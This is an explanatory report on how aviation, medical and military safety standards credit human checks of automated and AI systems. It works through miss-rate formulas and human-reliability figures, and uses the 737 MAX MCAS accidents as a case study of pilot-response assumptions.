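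mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's account of the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes a change that would affect the caps. If an AI system demonstrably made operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or go below a set minimum, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case. This would relax the ban on reductions in Issue 02, at least in some cases. The credit would be for the accidents that the AI prevents, which a manufacturer might find easier to measure than the errors that pilots catch.

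The same account describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In "remote oversight", a person intervenes after an alert. In "delegated oversight", an independent technical system does the monitoring a person would otherwise do. EASA intends both to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. Delegated oversight stretches the meaning of "human oversight" considerably, although an independent monitor that does not suffer from fatigue could well catch more errors than a person waiting for an alarm.

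The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. Its position would rule out level 2B and everything above it, as well as automatic decisions at level 2A. One of its reasons is that AI can make up answers without alerting the user. That danger is real, but AI can also make up advice, so keeping the final decision with the pilot helps only if the pilot can recognize when the advice is made up.

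EASA now warns in its conference paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. EASA also says that an AI tool an approved aviation organisation uses in its own work may not need formal qualification if someone or something verifies its outputs "fully and independently". If people rely on the output without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This condition is much stricter than having a person who could review the output.

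### The American roadmap and the industry standard

The FAA published its Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance in July 2024. Its main distinction is between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which continues to change in use, whereas EASA built its approach on levels of human authority. The FAA wants to introduce AI gradually, starting where the risks are lower, and to work within existing safety rules and industry standards as far as possible.

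The FAA also advises against treating AI as if it were a person, and keeps responsibility with the people who design and use it. EASA's language of human-AI "teaming" and "shared situation awareness" does liken AI to a person, although EASA adds that AI has only a representation of the situation, not awareness of it. This matters because a pilot who thinks of a system as a colleague may expect it to warn when its output is uncertain, which it will do only if it was designed to. The four categories in the FAA's later automation framework are closer to EASA's scale but cover all kinds of automation, not just AI.

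Both regulators look to industry for the detailed engineering methods. A joint group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing a standard for developing machine-learning components. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) cites a 2025 open consultation on a process standard for aviation products that use AI. According to Tan, ED-324 was still a draft in October 2026.

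The standard covers how to develop and verify a machine-learning component, so it won't settle how much authority a pilot should keep. It could still affect EASA's caps, because EASA expects to draw some of its missing methods of compliance from this group's work. EASA has also promised to revisit the caps as experience grows, though the standard would not provide that experience.

### EASA's levels beside the medical tiers

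EASA's Levels 1, 2 and 3 resemble the medical tiers of inform, drive, and treat or diagnose, but they aren't equivalent. The table below compares them, along with the four degrees of autonomy from IMDRF's N81.

| EASA level | Nearest medical tier | Nearest degree of autonomy in N81 | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Inform | Non-autonomous | Software that analyses a scan to make a diagnosis is in the top medical tier |
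| 1B | Inform or drive | Non-autonomous | Listing options informs, but guiding the next treatment drives |
| 2A | Treat | Supervised | The tiers don't ask whether the user can override an action |
| 2B | None | Supervised | The tiers have no category for shared or changing tasks |
| 3A | Treat | Conditionally autonomous, roughly | EASA's user responds to alerts, while N81 software bypasses the user for certain results |
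| 3B | Treat or diagnose | Fully autonomous | Software in the top medical tier may still have a doctor reading every result |

The two scales can rank products in opposite order. Software that identifies whether a stroke comes from a clot or a bleed only analyses information, and the doctor chooses and gives the treatment. EASA's definitions would therefore put the software at 1A, the lowest level in Issue 02, but it is in the top medical tier. A program that lists possible cancer drugs would be at 1B because it supports a choice, but it can be in the lowest medical tier.

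In medicine, moving a product to a lower tier can directly lower its risk category. In aviation, moving a product from 2A to 1B may remove some objectives, but the assurance level stays the same unless the hazard assessment shows that failures would do less harm. Manufacturers therefore gain less from describing a product as advisory in aviation than in medicine.

Another difference is that the medical framework bases severity on how ill the patient is, while aviation bases it on what a particular failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. A program for critically ill patients counts as being used in a critical situation even if one of its functions only changes the colour of a chart. An aircraft manufacturer would assess failures of that function separately.

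N81's degrees of autonomy match EASA's levels better than the tiers do, because the degrees and levels both describe what the software does without a person's approval. But N81 doesn't turn the degrees into a rating. The FDA's discussion grid of August 2026 is closer to EASA's approach, because it grades autonomy and consequences separately. On such a grid, a regulator could see that the stroke software scores low for autonomy and high for consequences.

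## Does a human check lower the severity of a hazard or only its probability?

Regulators who grade autonomy and consequences separately still have to decide whether a human check makes the consequences less severe or only less likely. Suppose the skin-clinic software labels a melanoma benign, but the dermatologist notices and the patient has a biopsy on time. The error has wasted only a few minutes. If the check counts as reducing severity, wrong labels do less harm where a dermatologist reviews them, so the hazard deserves a milder rating. If it counts as reducing only probability, a missed melanoma is as deadly in this clinic as anywhere else, and the dermatologist just makes such deaths rarer.

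A human check lowers the severity of a hazard if regulators rate the hazard by its usual result, but only the probability if they rate it by its worst result. Suppose an AI labels 100 cancers as benign and a dermatologist catches 90 of the errors. The usual result of an error is then a short delay, but ten patients still go home with an untreated cancer, which is as severe as it would have been without the check.

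The choice affects what a manufacturer has to prove, because in aviation a milder severity class has lighter requirements. A manufacturer could also count the same check twice, first to lower the severity and then again when estimating the probability.

### A formula for uncaught errors

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. For a machine with a human checker, this means

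P(harm) = P(machine error) × P(human miss, given a machine error).

The formula assumes that every uncaught error causes harm. It also leaves out mistakes that the person makes when the machine is right.

If the machine errs in 1 of 100 cases and the person misses 10% of those errors, harm occurs in

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 1 of 1,000 cases.

Now suppose that the wrong output itself misleads the person, for example because a confident "benign" discourages a second look. If the miss rate rises to 50%, harm occurs in

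0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, or 1 of 200 cases.

The software is no worse than before, but it harms five times as many patients. A study that measured how often doctors miss melanomas without the software might have found the 10% rate without detecting the 50% rate.

A human check changes only the probability of the harm. A death is equally severe whether it happens in 1 in 1,000 cases or 1 in 200. A fuller account would also list the smaller harms from errors that people catch, such as delays and repeated tests. If a machine made 100 errors in 10,000 cases and people missed 10% of them, there would be 10 serious harms and 90 short delays. An assessor who recorded the 90 delays as the outcome and left out the 10 serious harms would wrongly conclude that the check lowers severity.

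### ISO 14971 puts the clinician in the probability

The medical risk standard ISO 14971 supports the view that a human check lowers only a hazard's probability. ISO's guidance on the standard gives the probability of harm as P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm. India adopted the guidance unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023).

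The guidance gives the example of a device with a mains wire under its cover. The insulation has to crack and fall off, and the user has to switch the device on and then remove the cover. Together, these events have a probability of 1 in 100,000, which is P1. The user may then touch the wire. P2 is 0.1 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death, so the probability of death is

0.00001 × 0.001 = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million.

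One hazardous situation can have several outcomes, each with its own severity and probability. Manufacturers define their own severity levels, but these "should not include any element of probability".

Some safety measures reduce severity. The guidance mentions voltages below 42 volts and motors too weak to crush a hand, which limit the injury whether or not anyone is paying attention. An alarm belongs with the measures that prevent a hazardous situation from leading to harm. It works only if the user responds, so it lowers P2.

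A clinician's check works the same way. In another example from the guidance, a blood analyser reports a glucose level that is too high because the manufacturer assigned wrong calibration values. P1 covers everything up to the moment the clinician receives the result. P2 covers what follows, including whether the clinician believes the number, acts on it and harms the patient by doing so. ISO 14971 excludes decisions about whether to use a device, but the guidance makes clear that this exclusion doesn't cover clinical decisions based on a wrong result.

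According to the guidance, clinicians are likely to question a large error that contradicts everything else they know about the patient, but they tend to accept a plausible one. P2 therefore depends on the kind of error. An analyser that reports ten times the true glucose level will probably prompt a repeat test, while one that reads 40% too high may lead to a needless dose of insulin. The guidance tells manufacturers to concentrate on reducing P1 because they have little influence over what clinicians do.

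The split is optional, however. If a manufacturer can estimate only one of the two probabilities, it can cautiously set the other to 1. The guidance gives software failure as an example of a probability that is hard to estimate. If the manufacturer can't estimate the probability of harm at all, it has to judge the risk by severity alone. The clinician's check then doesn't enter the calculation, which gives the manufacturer a reason to describe the check as making the harm milder.

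### How a hospital procedure can lower a software class

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, gives credit for a human check more directly. It has three safety classes, and the class determines how much of the development work the manufacturer must document. The current rule comes from an amendment that the Slovenian standards institute published as SIST's *Medical device software* (2015):

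- Class A applies if the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the risk is acceptable once the manufacturer has considered controls outside the software.
- Class B applies if the risk is still unacceptable after those controls, but the possible harm is not a serious injury.
- Class C applies if the risk is still unacceptable and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

A note to the rule says that outside controls can be hardware, an independent software system or "health care procedures". A manufacturer can add such a control after first classifying the software and then reclassify it. A hospital procedure that requires a doctor to confirm each result could therefore move software from class C straight to class A, even though an error the doctor misses could still kill a patient.

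The 2006 edition allowed only hardware controls to lower the class, and only by one step. The amendment introduced what its drafters call a risk-based approach. Severity still separates class B from class C, but class A now depends on whether the risk is acceptable, and risk includes probability. Lowering the class because of a doctor's check therefore assumes that the check makes harm less probable, although the class letter doesn't show this.

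A further rule should make this credit hard to earn. As the Johner Institute quotes it, manufacturers must assume when they classify software that the probability of a software failure is 1. With a doctor who misses one error in ten, the formula then gives

1 × 0.10 = 0.10.

A 10% chance of a fatal error getting through would be unacceptable, so an ordinary human check should not be enough to take life-critical software out of class C. But manufacturers set their own limits for acceptable risk, and the amendment doesn't specify how effective an outside control has to be.

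The Johner Institute accepts a user who checks values as a control outside the software, but says the manufacturer must verify that the check works, usually through usability tests. Counting the check can lower the software's safety class, which reduces the documentation required. Class C requires a documented detailed design, class B requires an architecture and several stages of testing, and class A requires neither the architecture nor the detailed design. The institute still advises developers to work to class C, because good developers would do most of this work anyway and arguing about the class can take more time than a lower class would save.

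The next edition of IEC 62304 would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour, the lower corresponding roughly to class A, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). A human check could then no longer move software from C to B, but it could still move it to the lower level. In July 2026, the Johner Institute expected another draft before publication, perhaps in 2029.

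### The severity reading in aviation and in N12

Under Section 25.1309, the American rule for aircraft systems, a human check can lower the severity of a hazard. A failure that would crash the aircraft if the crew did nothing can be rated major rather than catastrophic because the crew is expected to respond.

The FAA handles equipment quite differently. In one of its examples, a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which can stay hidden for many flights. If the hidden failure is present 1/1,000 of the time, the other may occur at most about once in a million flight hours:

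0.001 × 0.000001 = 0.000000001, or 1 in a billion.

The FAA applies similar reasoning to alerts. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the combination of that failure and a broken warning must be extremely improbable. The analysis therefore includes the probability that the warning light fails, but in effect assumes that the pilot always notices the light and responds.

N12, the medical regulators' framework, ranks software only by "impact", which leaves open whether a human check lowers severity or probability. But when stroke software drops from category IV to II because it only informs the doctor, a wrong output that the doctor relies on can still kill the patient. The lower category therefore makes sense only if that harm is less probable, because doctors catch most such errors or rarely base the decision on the software.

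### The miss rate behind a lower aviation class

If a failure is put in a milder class only because the crew is expected to act, the pilots must be reliable enough to keep the worst outcome within its original probability limit. Their highest acceptable miss rate is therefore the original class's limit divided by the milder class's limit. The earlier example of a catastrophic condition that becomes major follows this rule.

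| Change of class | Limit per flight hour | Highest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous to major | 10⁻⁷ becomes 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 |
| Catastrophic to hazardous | 10⁻⁹ becomes 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 100 |
| Catastrophic to major | 10⁻⁹ becomes 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10,000 |
| Catastrophic to minor | 10⁻⁹ becomes 10⁻³ | 1 in 1,000,000 |

These figures apply to a fault that occurs as often as the new class permits, but equipment is often more reliable than that. If the fault occurs only once in 10 million hours and pilots miss it 1 time in 100, there is still only one catastrophe in a billion hours. But the milder class doesn't require equipment that reliable.

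Testing can't confirm the strictest of these rates. To show with 95% confidence that pilots miss no more than 1 in 10,000 faults, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 trials without a miss. If 30 crews all respond correctly in a simulator, the result rules out only miss rates above roughly 10%.

### What human-reliability analysts assume

Nuclear engineers have had to quantify human error since the 1970s, because a reactor's risk assessment is incomplete if it leaves out the operators. Their best-known source is the handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. It includes estimates for people checking other people's work and for control-room teams diagnosing an abnormal event.

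| Task | Estimated probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Routine check of another person's work, without written materials | 1 in 5 |
| The same check with written materials | 1 in 10 |
| One-off check when something has alerted the checker | 1 in 20 |
| Check in which the checker takes part actively, such as by making a measurement | 1 in 100 |
| Diagnosis within 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| Diagnosis within 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
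| Diagnosis within 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |

On these figures, a team needs about an hour to bring its failure rate down to 1 in 10,000. Changing a hazard's rating from catastrophic to major can require the same reliability of pilots, who may have only seconds. The estimates are rough. Swain and Guttmann relied heavily on expert judgement and gave the checking figures an uncertainty factor of five in each direction, so a listed rate of 1 in 10 could be anywhere from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2. A pilot who has practised a particular emergency many times may also do much better than a technician who checks valves. The table does not show how pilots have responded to real failures, but it gives no support for assuming a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by default.

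HEART, a method that the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams published in 1986, puts the failure rate at only 2 in 100,000 for a person who responds to a system command with the help of an automated supervisor. The figure applies only when the supervisor interprets the state of the system accurately, so it doesn't cover a person who has to catch the automation's own errors. For a fairly simple task that someone does quickly or with little attention, HEART gives a failure rate of 9 in 100.

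Chemical companies explicitly limit the credit they give human checks. In layer of protection analysis, engineers assign each barrier a probability of failing when needed, and multiply these probabilities to see whether an accident is rare enough. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, suggested values in its 2001 book on the method. An operator who responds to an alarm from the ordinary control system gets a failure probability of at least 1 in 10, even for a simple, well-documented action with 40 minutes to do it. The operator gets no credit if the alarm depends on the sensor that caused the problem, because the barrier must be independent of the fault.

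If a human check counts for at most a factor of ten, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 flight hours would lead to an uncaught error once in a million hours, which is a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic condition. Aircraft differ from chemical plants, and good crew training might justify more credit. But a process engineer would have to argue for that openly, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can get a factor of 10,000 by assigning the hazard to a less severe class.

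### When the machine and the reader miss the same cases

Multiplying the machine's overall error rate by the reader's overall miss rate gives the probability that both fail only if they fail independently. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2002) examines this assumption for computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a human reader. Its approach comes from engineering research on backup systems, where two different components protect each other well if they fail on different cases, but badly if the same cases are hard for both.

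An invented example shows the effect. Of all the cancers in a screening programme, 80% are easy to see and 20% are hard:

| | Share of cancers | Software misses | Reader misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard | 20% | 30% | 55% | 16.5% |
| All cancers | 100% | 10% | 15% | 3.5% |

Within each row, the software and the reader fail independently. Someone who knew only the overall rates would expect both to miss 1.5% of cancers (0.10 × 0.15). The true figure is 3.5%, more than twice as high, because the software's misses are concentrated among the cancers that the reader also finds hard. The general formula is

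P(both miss) = average software miss rate × average reader miss rate + covariance.

The covariance, here 2 percentage points, measures how far the two miss rates rise and fall together from case to case. It would be zero if the software's miss rate were unrelated to the reader's, and negative if each tended to do well on the cases where the other did badly. A negative covariance is the best reason to combine a person with a machine, because the pair then misses fewer cases than it would if their misses were independent.

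Up to this point, the reader looks at the X-ray as if the software weren't there. That matches a procedure in which the reader first searches the image alone and then looks at the software's marks. Strigini and colleagues compare such a parallel model with a sequential one, in which the reader's decision depends on what the software has shown. For each type of case, the reader then has two miss rates, one for when the software succeeds and one for when it fails:

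P(reader misses) = P(software succeeds) × P(reader misses, given success) + P(software fails) × P(reader misses, given failure).

In the invented programme, unaided readers miss 35% of the cancers that the software also misses (3.5 ÷ 10). Suppose they come to treat an unmarked image as reassuring, and their miss rate on those cancers rises to 50%. Suppose also that the marks help them with the other cancers, of which they now miss only 8%. Overall, they miss

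0.90 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.122, or 12.2% of cancers,

compared with 15% without the software. The software saves lives in this example, and it also makes the readers worse at catching its errors. A trial that compared only the totals would show the benefit and hide the weaker check.

The sequential model also shows why readers' miss rate may not carry over to a new version of the software. If an update halves the software's misses from 10% to 5% of cancers, but the remaining ones are the hardest to detect and readers miss 80% of them, the share of cancers that both miss falls from 5% to 4%. It would have fallen to 2.5% if readers had still missed only half of the cancers that the software missed.

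Experiments can test whether real readers behave like this. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested the effect of wrong output directly in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed data from 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms with and without the software. They warn that computer aids can make decisions worse and that common assessment methods may not reveal this.

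Swain and Guttmann's handbook corrects for the same problem among people. If two workers' errors are connected, for example because one trusts the other, it raises the second worker's failure probability. A second worker who would fail 1% of the time alone fails about 6% of the time with low dependence, 15% with moderate dependence and just over 50% with high dependence. Even a nearly perfect second worker fails about 5% of the time under the low-dependence formula. Swain and Guttmann designed these formulas for human tasks, so applying them to a person who checks software is only an analogy, but it suggests that a small amount of trust can matter more than a large difference in skill.

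### A military scale that keeps severity separate

The US Department of Defense took another approach in MIL-STD-882E, its 2012 standard for system safety. Assessors first rate the severity of the possible accident, from negligible to catastrophic. They then place the software in one of five control categories:

1. Autonomous software controls hardware, and nobody has a planned opportunity to detect an error and intervene safely.
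2. Semi-autonomous software controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. This category also covers software that displays information on which an operator must act immediately to prevent an accident.
3. Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or produces information for critical decisions. In both cases, the system must have several independent protections against each hazardous condition.
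4. Influential software informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident doesn't require the operator to act.
5. Software in the last category has no influence on safety.

Severity and control category together give a criticality index, which sets how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software. An index of 1 requires the most work, including safety analysis of the code itself.

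| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A human check can move software to a lower row of the table but can't change its severity column, so an accident that could kill stays catastrophic no matter who reviews the output. The check also counts for less than it does in the medical tiers. For catastrophic hazards, software that tells an operator to act immediately needs the same work as software that acts by itself. The third category requires several independent protections, so a single doctor reading the output would not be enough.

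On this scale, the stroke software would probably be semi-autonomous, with an index of 1, if doctors had to act on its result immediately with no other safeguard. N12 also puts diagnostic stroke software in its top category. But a manufacturer can't lower the military index just by describing the output as information, because the category depends on what else would prevent the accident.

The military scale shares a weakness with the medical one. Assessors choose the category from the system's design, and nobody has to measure how many errors the operator catches. The military scale does at least keep the credit for other protections visible, because readers can see from the two ratings that the possible accident is catastrophic and that the lighter requirements depend on those protections.

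### When a milder rating is justified

Rating every hazard as if nobody would respond isn't workable. If the pilots of a twin-engined airliner did nothing after an engine failed on take-off, they could lose control and crash. Many ordinary failures would therefore be rated catastrophic, and engineers could no longer use the severity classes to decide where to concentrate their work. Aviation keeps the scale usable by lowering a hazard's severity to account for the crew's expected response, which has some justification for failures that are obvious, familiar and well covered in training.

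The discount is easiest to defend when the person's failure wouldn't lead to the worst outcome, either because a physical limit caps the harm, as with the weak motor, or because the person only reduces damage that would be modest anyway. It can also be reasonable when the machine is the person's backup.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through an example in which a camera and a neural network look for "no entry" signs at an airport and alert pilots who are about to taxi into a restricted area. At 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot's reaction and another 20 metres while braking. If the system has to detect a sign from 85 metres away, that leaves little more than a second to recognise it.

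Pai rates the loss of this alert as minor, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour, although an aircraft in the wrong place could cause a serious accident. The pilots are already looking for the signs, and the alert is a backup for when they are distracted. Losing it reduces the safety margin, but the pilots' own checks remain the main protection. The rating is sound as long as pilots keep looking. If they began to wait for the alert, its loss could lead directly to an accident, and "minor" would be wrong even though the equipment hadn't changed. Glare that hides a sign from both the camera and the crew would also weaken the argument.

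If the worst outcome still follows every time the person misses the error, the human check lowers only the probability of that outcome. An assessor can test for this by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. The autopilot that lands in fog could crash the plane, and the stroke software could contribute to a fatal bleed. A lower severity rating in such cases depends on how often the person misses the error, even if no one has written that rate down.

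Defenders of the aviation approach can argue that a made-up number is worse than an honest judgement. ISO's guidance partly supports them, since it recommends a qualitative estimate by experts over a highly uncertain figure. But an assessor who can't supply a precise miss rate doesn't have to assume it is zero. The chemical industry's factor of ten is also a rough judgement, and it leaves the severity of the accident unchanged.

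## Do pilots respond as safety assessments assume?

Boeing rated a hazard in the 737 MAX on the assumption that pilots would correct it promptly. Three airline crews faced that hazard within five months. One crew recovered. The other two, flying Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, crashed, and all 346 people on board died.

The flight-control function involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional software, not AI. Few other cases allow such a direct comparison between a safety assessment and what real crews did. For MCAS, investigators have published both Boeing's assumptions and the flight data.

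### What Boeing assumed about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was high. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too steep. To counter the engines' effect, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. The original version relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time and worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

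Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. To end the cycle, the pilots had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the electric trim, and then turn a wheel by hand to trim the aircraft.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board, lists four assumptions that Boeing used:

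1. Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
2. Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots act immediately to relieve the heavier control forces, for instance by re-trimming.
4. Trained crews follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing made the same assumptions about flight controls on all its models, and these assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", which allowed a design in which one faulty sensor could activate MCAS.

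Boeing also tested the hazard on pilots in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would move it, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement, regardless of its cause. It therefore didn't simulate the faults that could activate MCAS, such as a false sensor reading.

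In the real aircraft, a false reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. A crew in flight therefore had to work out which of several apparent problems, with different checklists, was the most urgent, while the pilots in the simulator had only one problem to recognise.

According to the 2020 final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot once took more than 10 seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic.

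### Three crews with the same fault

The NTSB compared the flights using the preliminary accident reports:

| | Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| First response to MCAS | Trimmed the nose up | Trimmed the nose up | Trimmed the nose up, but not far enough |
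| Cutout switches | Off, briefly on, then off for good | Left on | Off, then apparently on again |
| Outcome | Reached its destination | Crashed into the Java Sea, 189 deaths | Crashed near Ejere, 157 deaths |

For about six minutes, the crew of Lion Air 610 responded as Boeing's third assumption predicted, countering each automatic nose-down movement by trimming the nose back up. They did this more than 20 times, but failed to counter the last few movements fully. Meanwhile, they were asking air traffic control for their altitude and speed. They never went on to treat the problem as a runaway stabiliser and use the cutout switches. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

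The Ethiopian crew had more information because the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual after the Lion Air crash. The change described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The captain and first officer discussed the switches after the second automatic movement and apparently used them shortly afterwards. But the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

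The two crews failed at different steps of the human check. The Lion Air crew noticed the movement but didn't identify the right procedure, while the Ethiopian crew identified the procedure but didn't manage to complete the recovery.

The day before the crash, another crew faced the same fault on the same Lion Air aircraft and landed safely, with a third pilot in the cockpit. The captain turned the electric trim off, then on again, and the problem came back almost immediately, which confirmed the cause. After landing, he told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts. But Indonesia's final accident report found that the aircraft's log didn't mention the stick shaker or the runaway-stabiliser procedure, so the maintenance staff lacked vital information, and the fault was still there the next morning.

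The sensor was a common cause, because it both triggered the hazard and made the pilots less able to respond. Boeing needed the pilots' miss rate when a faulty sensor activated MCAS. Its simulator tests could measure only how pilots responded when the stabiliser moved and everything else looked normal.

Some of the responsibility may still lie with the crews. In its comments on Ethiopia's final report of 2022, the NTSB argued that the pilots could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. The earlier Lion Air crew's success also shows that recovery was possible. But a hazard rating should reflect what ordinary crews are likely to do. When it announced its recommendations, the NTSB (2019) said that it had examined the assumptions behind the design, not the pilots' actions.

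Three flights are too few to establish a miss rate, but they are hard to reconcile with a very low one. If 1 in 100 crews failed to recover from this fault, we would expect two crashes in about 200 such faults. Lowering a hazard's rating from catastrophic to major can require a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and at that rate we would expect two crashes in about 20,000 faults. Other crews may have handled the fault without anyone recording it, but that many unrecorded cases is implausible for an aircraft that had been in service for less than two years.

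After the first crash, the FAA did put a number on the crew's response. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes the formal assessment in December 2018 that led the agency to let the MAX keep flying. Peter DeFazio, then chair of the House committee, said the FAA had assumed that 99 of 100 crews would follow its new instructions and react within 10 seconds. The assessment still predicted as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the design. A National Academies panel later reviewed the FAA's method for Congress and recommended substantial changes. The 99% figure was probably far too optimistic, but others could challenge it because the FAA had written it down.

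### The NTSB's seven recommendations

In September 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to:

1. require Boeing to reconsider the MAX assessments that assumed an immediate, correct response, taking into account every alert the pilots might face, and to improve the design, procedures or training where needed;
2. require the same for all other large aircraft types certified in the United States;
3. tell foreign regulators about the second recommendation;
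4. develop sound methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures;
5. write those methods into its rules and guidance;
6. develop design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what to do first;
7. require such tools on large aircraft.

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 with new MCAS software. The software compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle is too high, and can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column. These changes made the aircraft safer mainly by relying less on the crew. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of regulators, had called for designs that remove or reduce hazards and minimise reliance on pilot action.

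Progress on the wider recommendations has been slower. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which prohibits the FAA from certifying a new or amended design for an airliner with 30 or more seats unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about pilots' response times. Test data, analysis or another technical method must support those assumptions, which must also reflect the scientific consensus. However, under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, the ban starts only the day after the FAA issues certain regulations, which are to follow an expert review of such assumptions. The text as of April 2026 still gives no start date.

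In August 2022, the FAA was still promising to evaluate its existing rules, policies and industry standards on how pilots interact with aircraft systems. Its 2024 rule on safety assessments and the accompanying circular dealt with some of the same problems, but the FAA did not list any of the NTSB's seven 2019 recommendations among those the rule addressed.

Since 27 December 2022, the FAA may certify a new large aircraft type only if its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. The requirement exempts designs whose manufacturers applied for certification before 27 December 2020. For the 737 MAX, Congress instead required specific improvements, including an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. New MAX aircraft must have these improvements starting one year after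 the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version, and existing aircraft must have them starting three years after that certification.

According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, airline pilots with varying levels of experience have taken part in the agency's evaluations since late 2021 to help determine training requirements for new airliners. The FAA says it is also looking more closely at manufacturers' assumptions about pilots, including how quickly they respond.

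### How long pilots take

Safety assessments usually assume that a pilot will respond to a flight-control failure within about four seconds, a figure that comes from guidance for test flights. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to correct it, but an airline pilot on an ordinary flight isn't expecting one. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) reports that the international review team found no studies supporting the FAA's recognition and reaction times. The team did find FAA studies in which private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions.

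Airline pilots also respond more slowly when they are surprised. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, presented 18 airline pilots with emergencies in a simulator, such as a stall or an engine failure. The pilots responded promptly and in similar ways when the emergencies came as they did in training, but more slowly and with more variation when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. A pilot can therefore pass every training check without showing how they would respond to a surprise.

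Preparing pilots can distort even an official test of their reactions. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how pilots react to an MCAS failure, held while the MAX was awaiting approval to fly again. According to the committee's report, Boeing staff reminded pilots beforehand to use the trim switch immediately, and the response then took about four seconds. In a separate test, a pilot took about 16 seconds, four times as long as an assessment based on the first result would assume.

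### Predicting crew errors before they happen

The manufacturers' association GAMA developed its 2024 method for predicting crew errors partly in response to the MAX accidents. A team of human factors specialists, pilots, system designers and safety engineers breaks the crew's work into tasks and checks each one against a list of possible errors, such as skipping a step, acting too late, using the wrong control or misreading a display.

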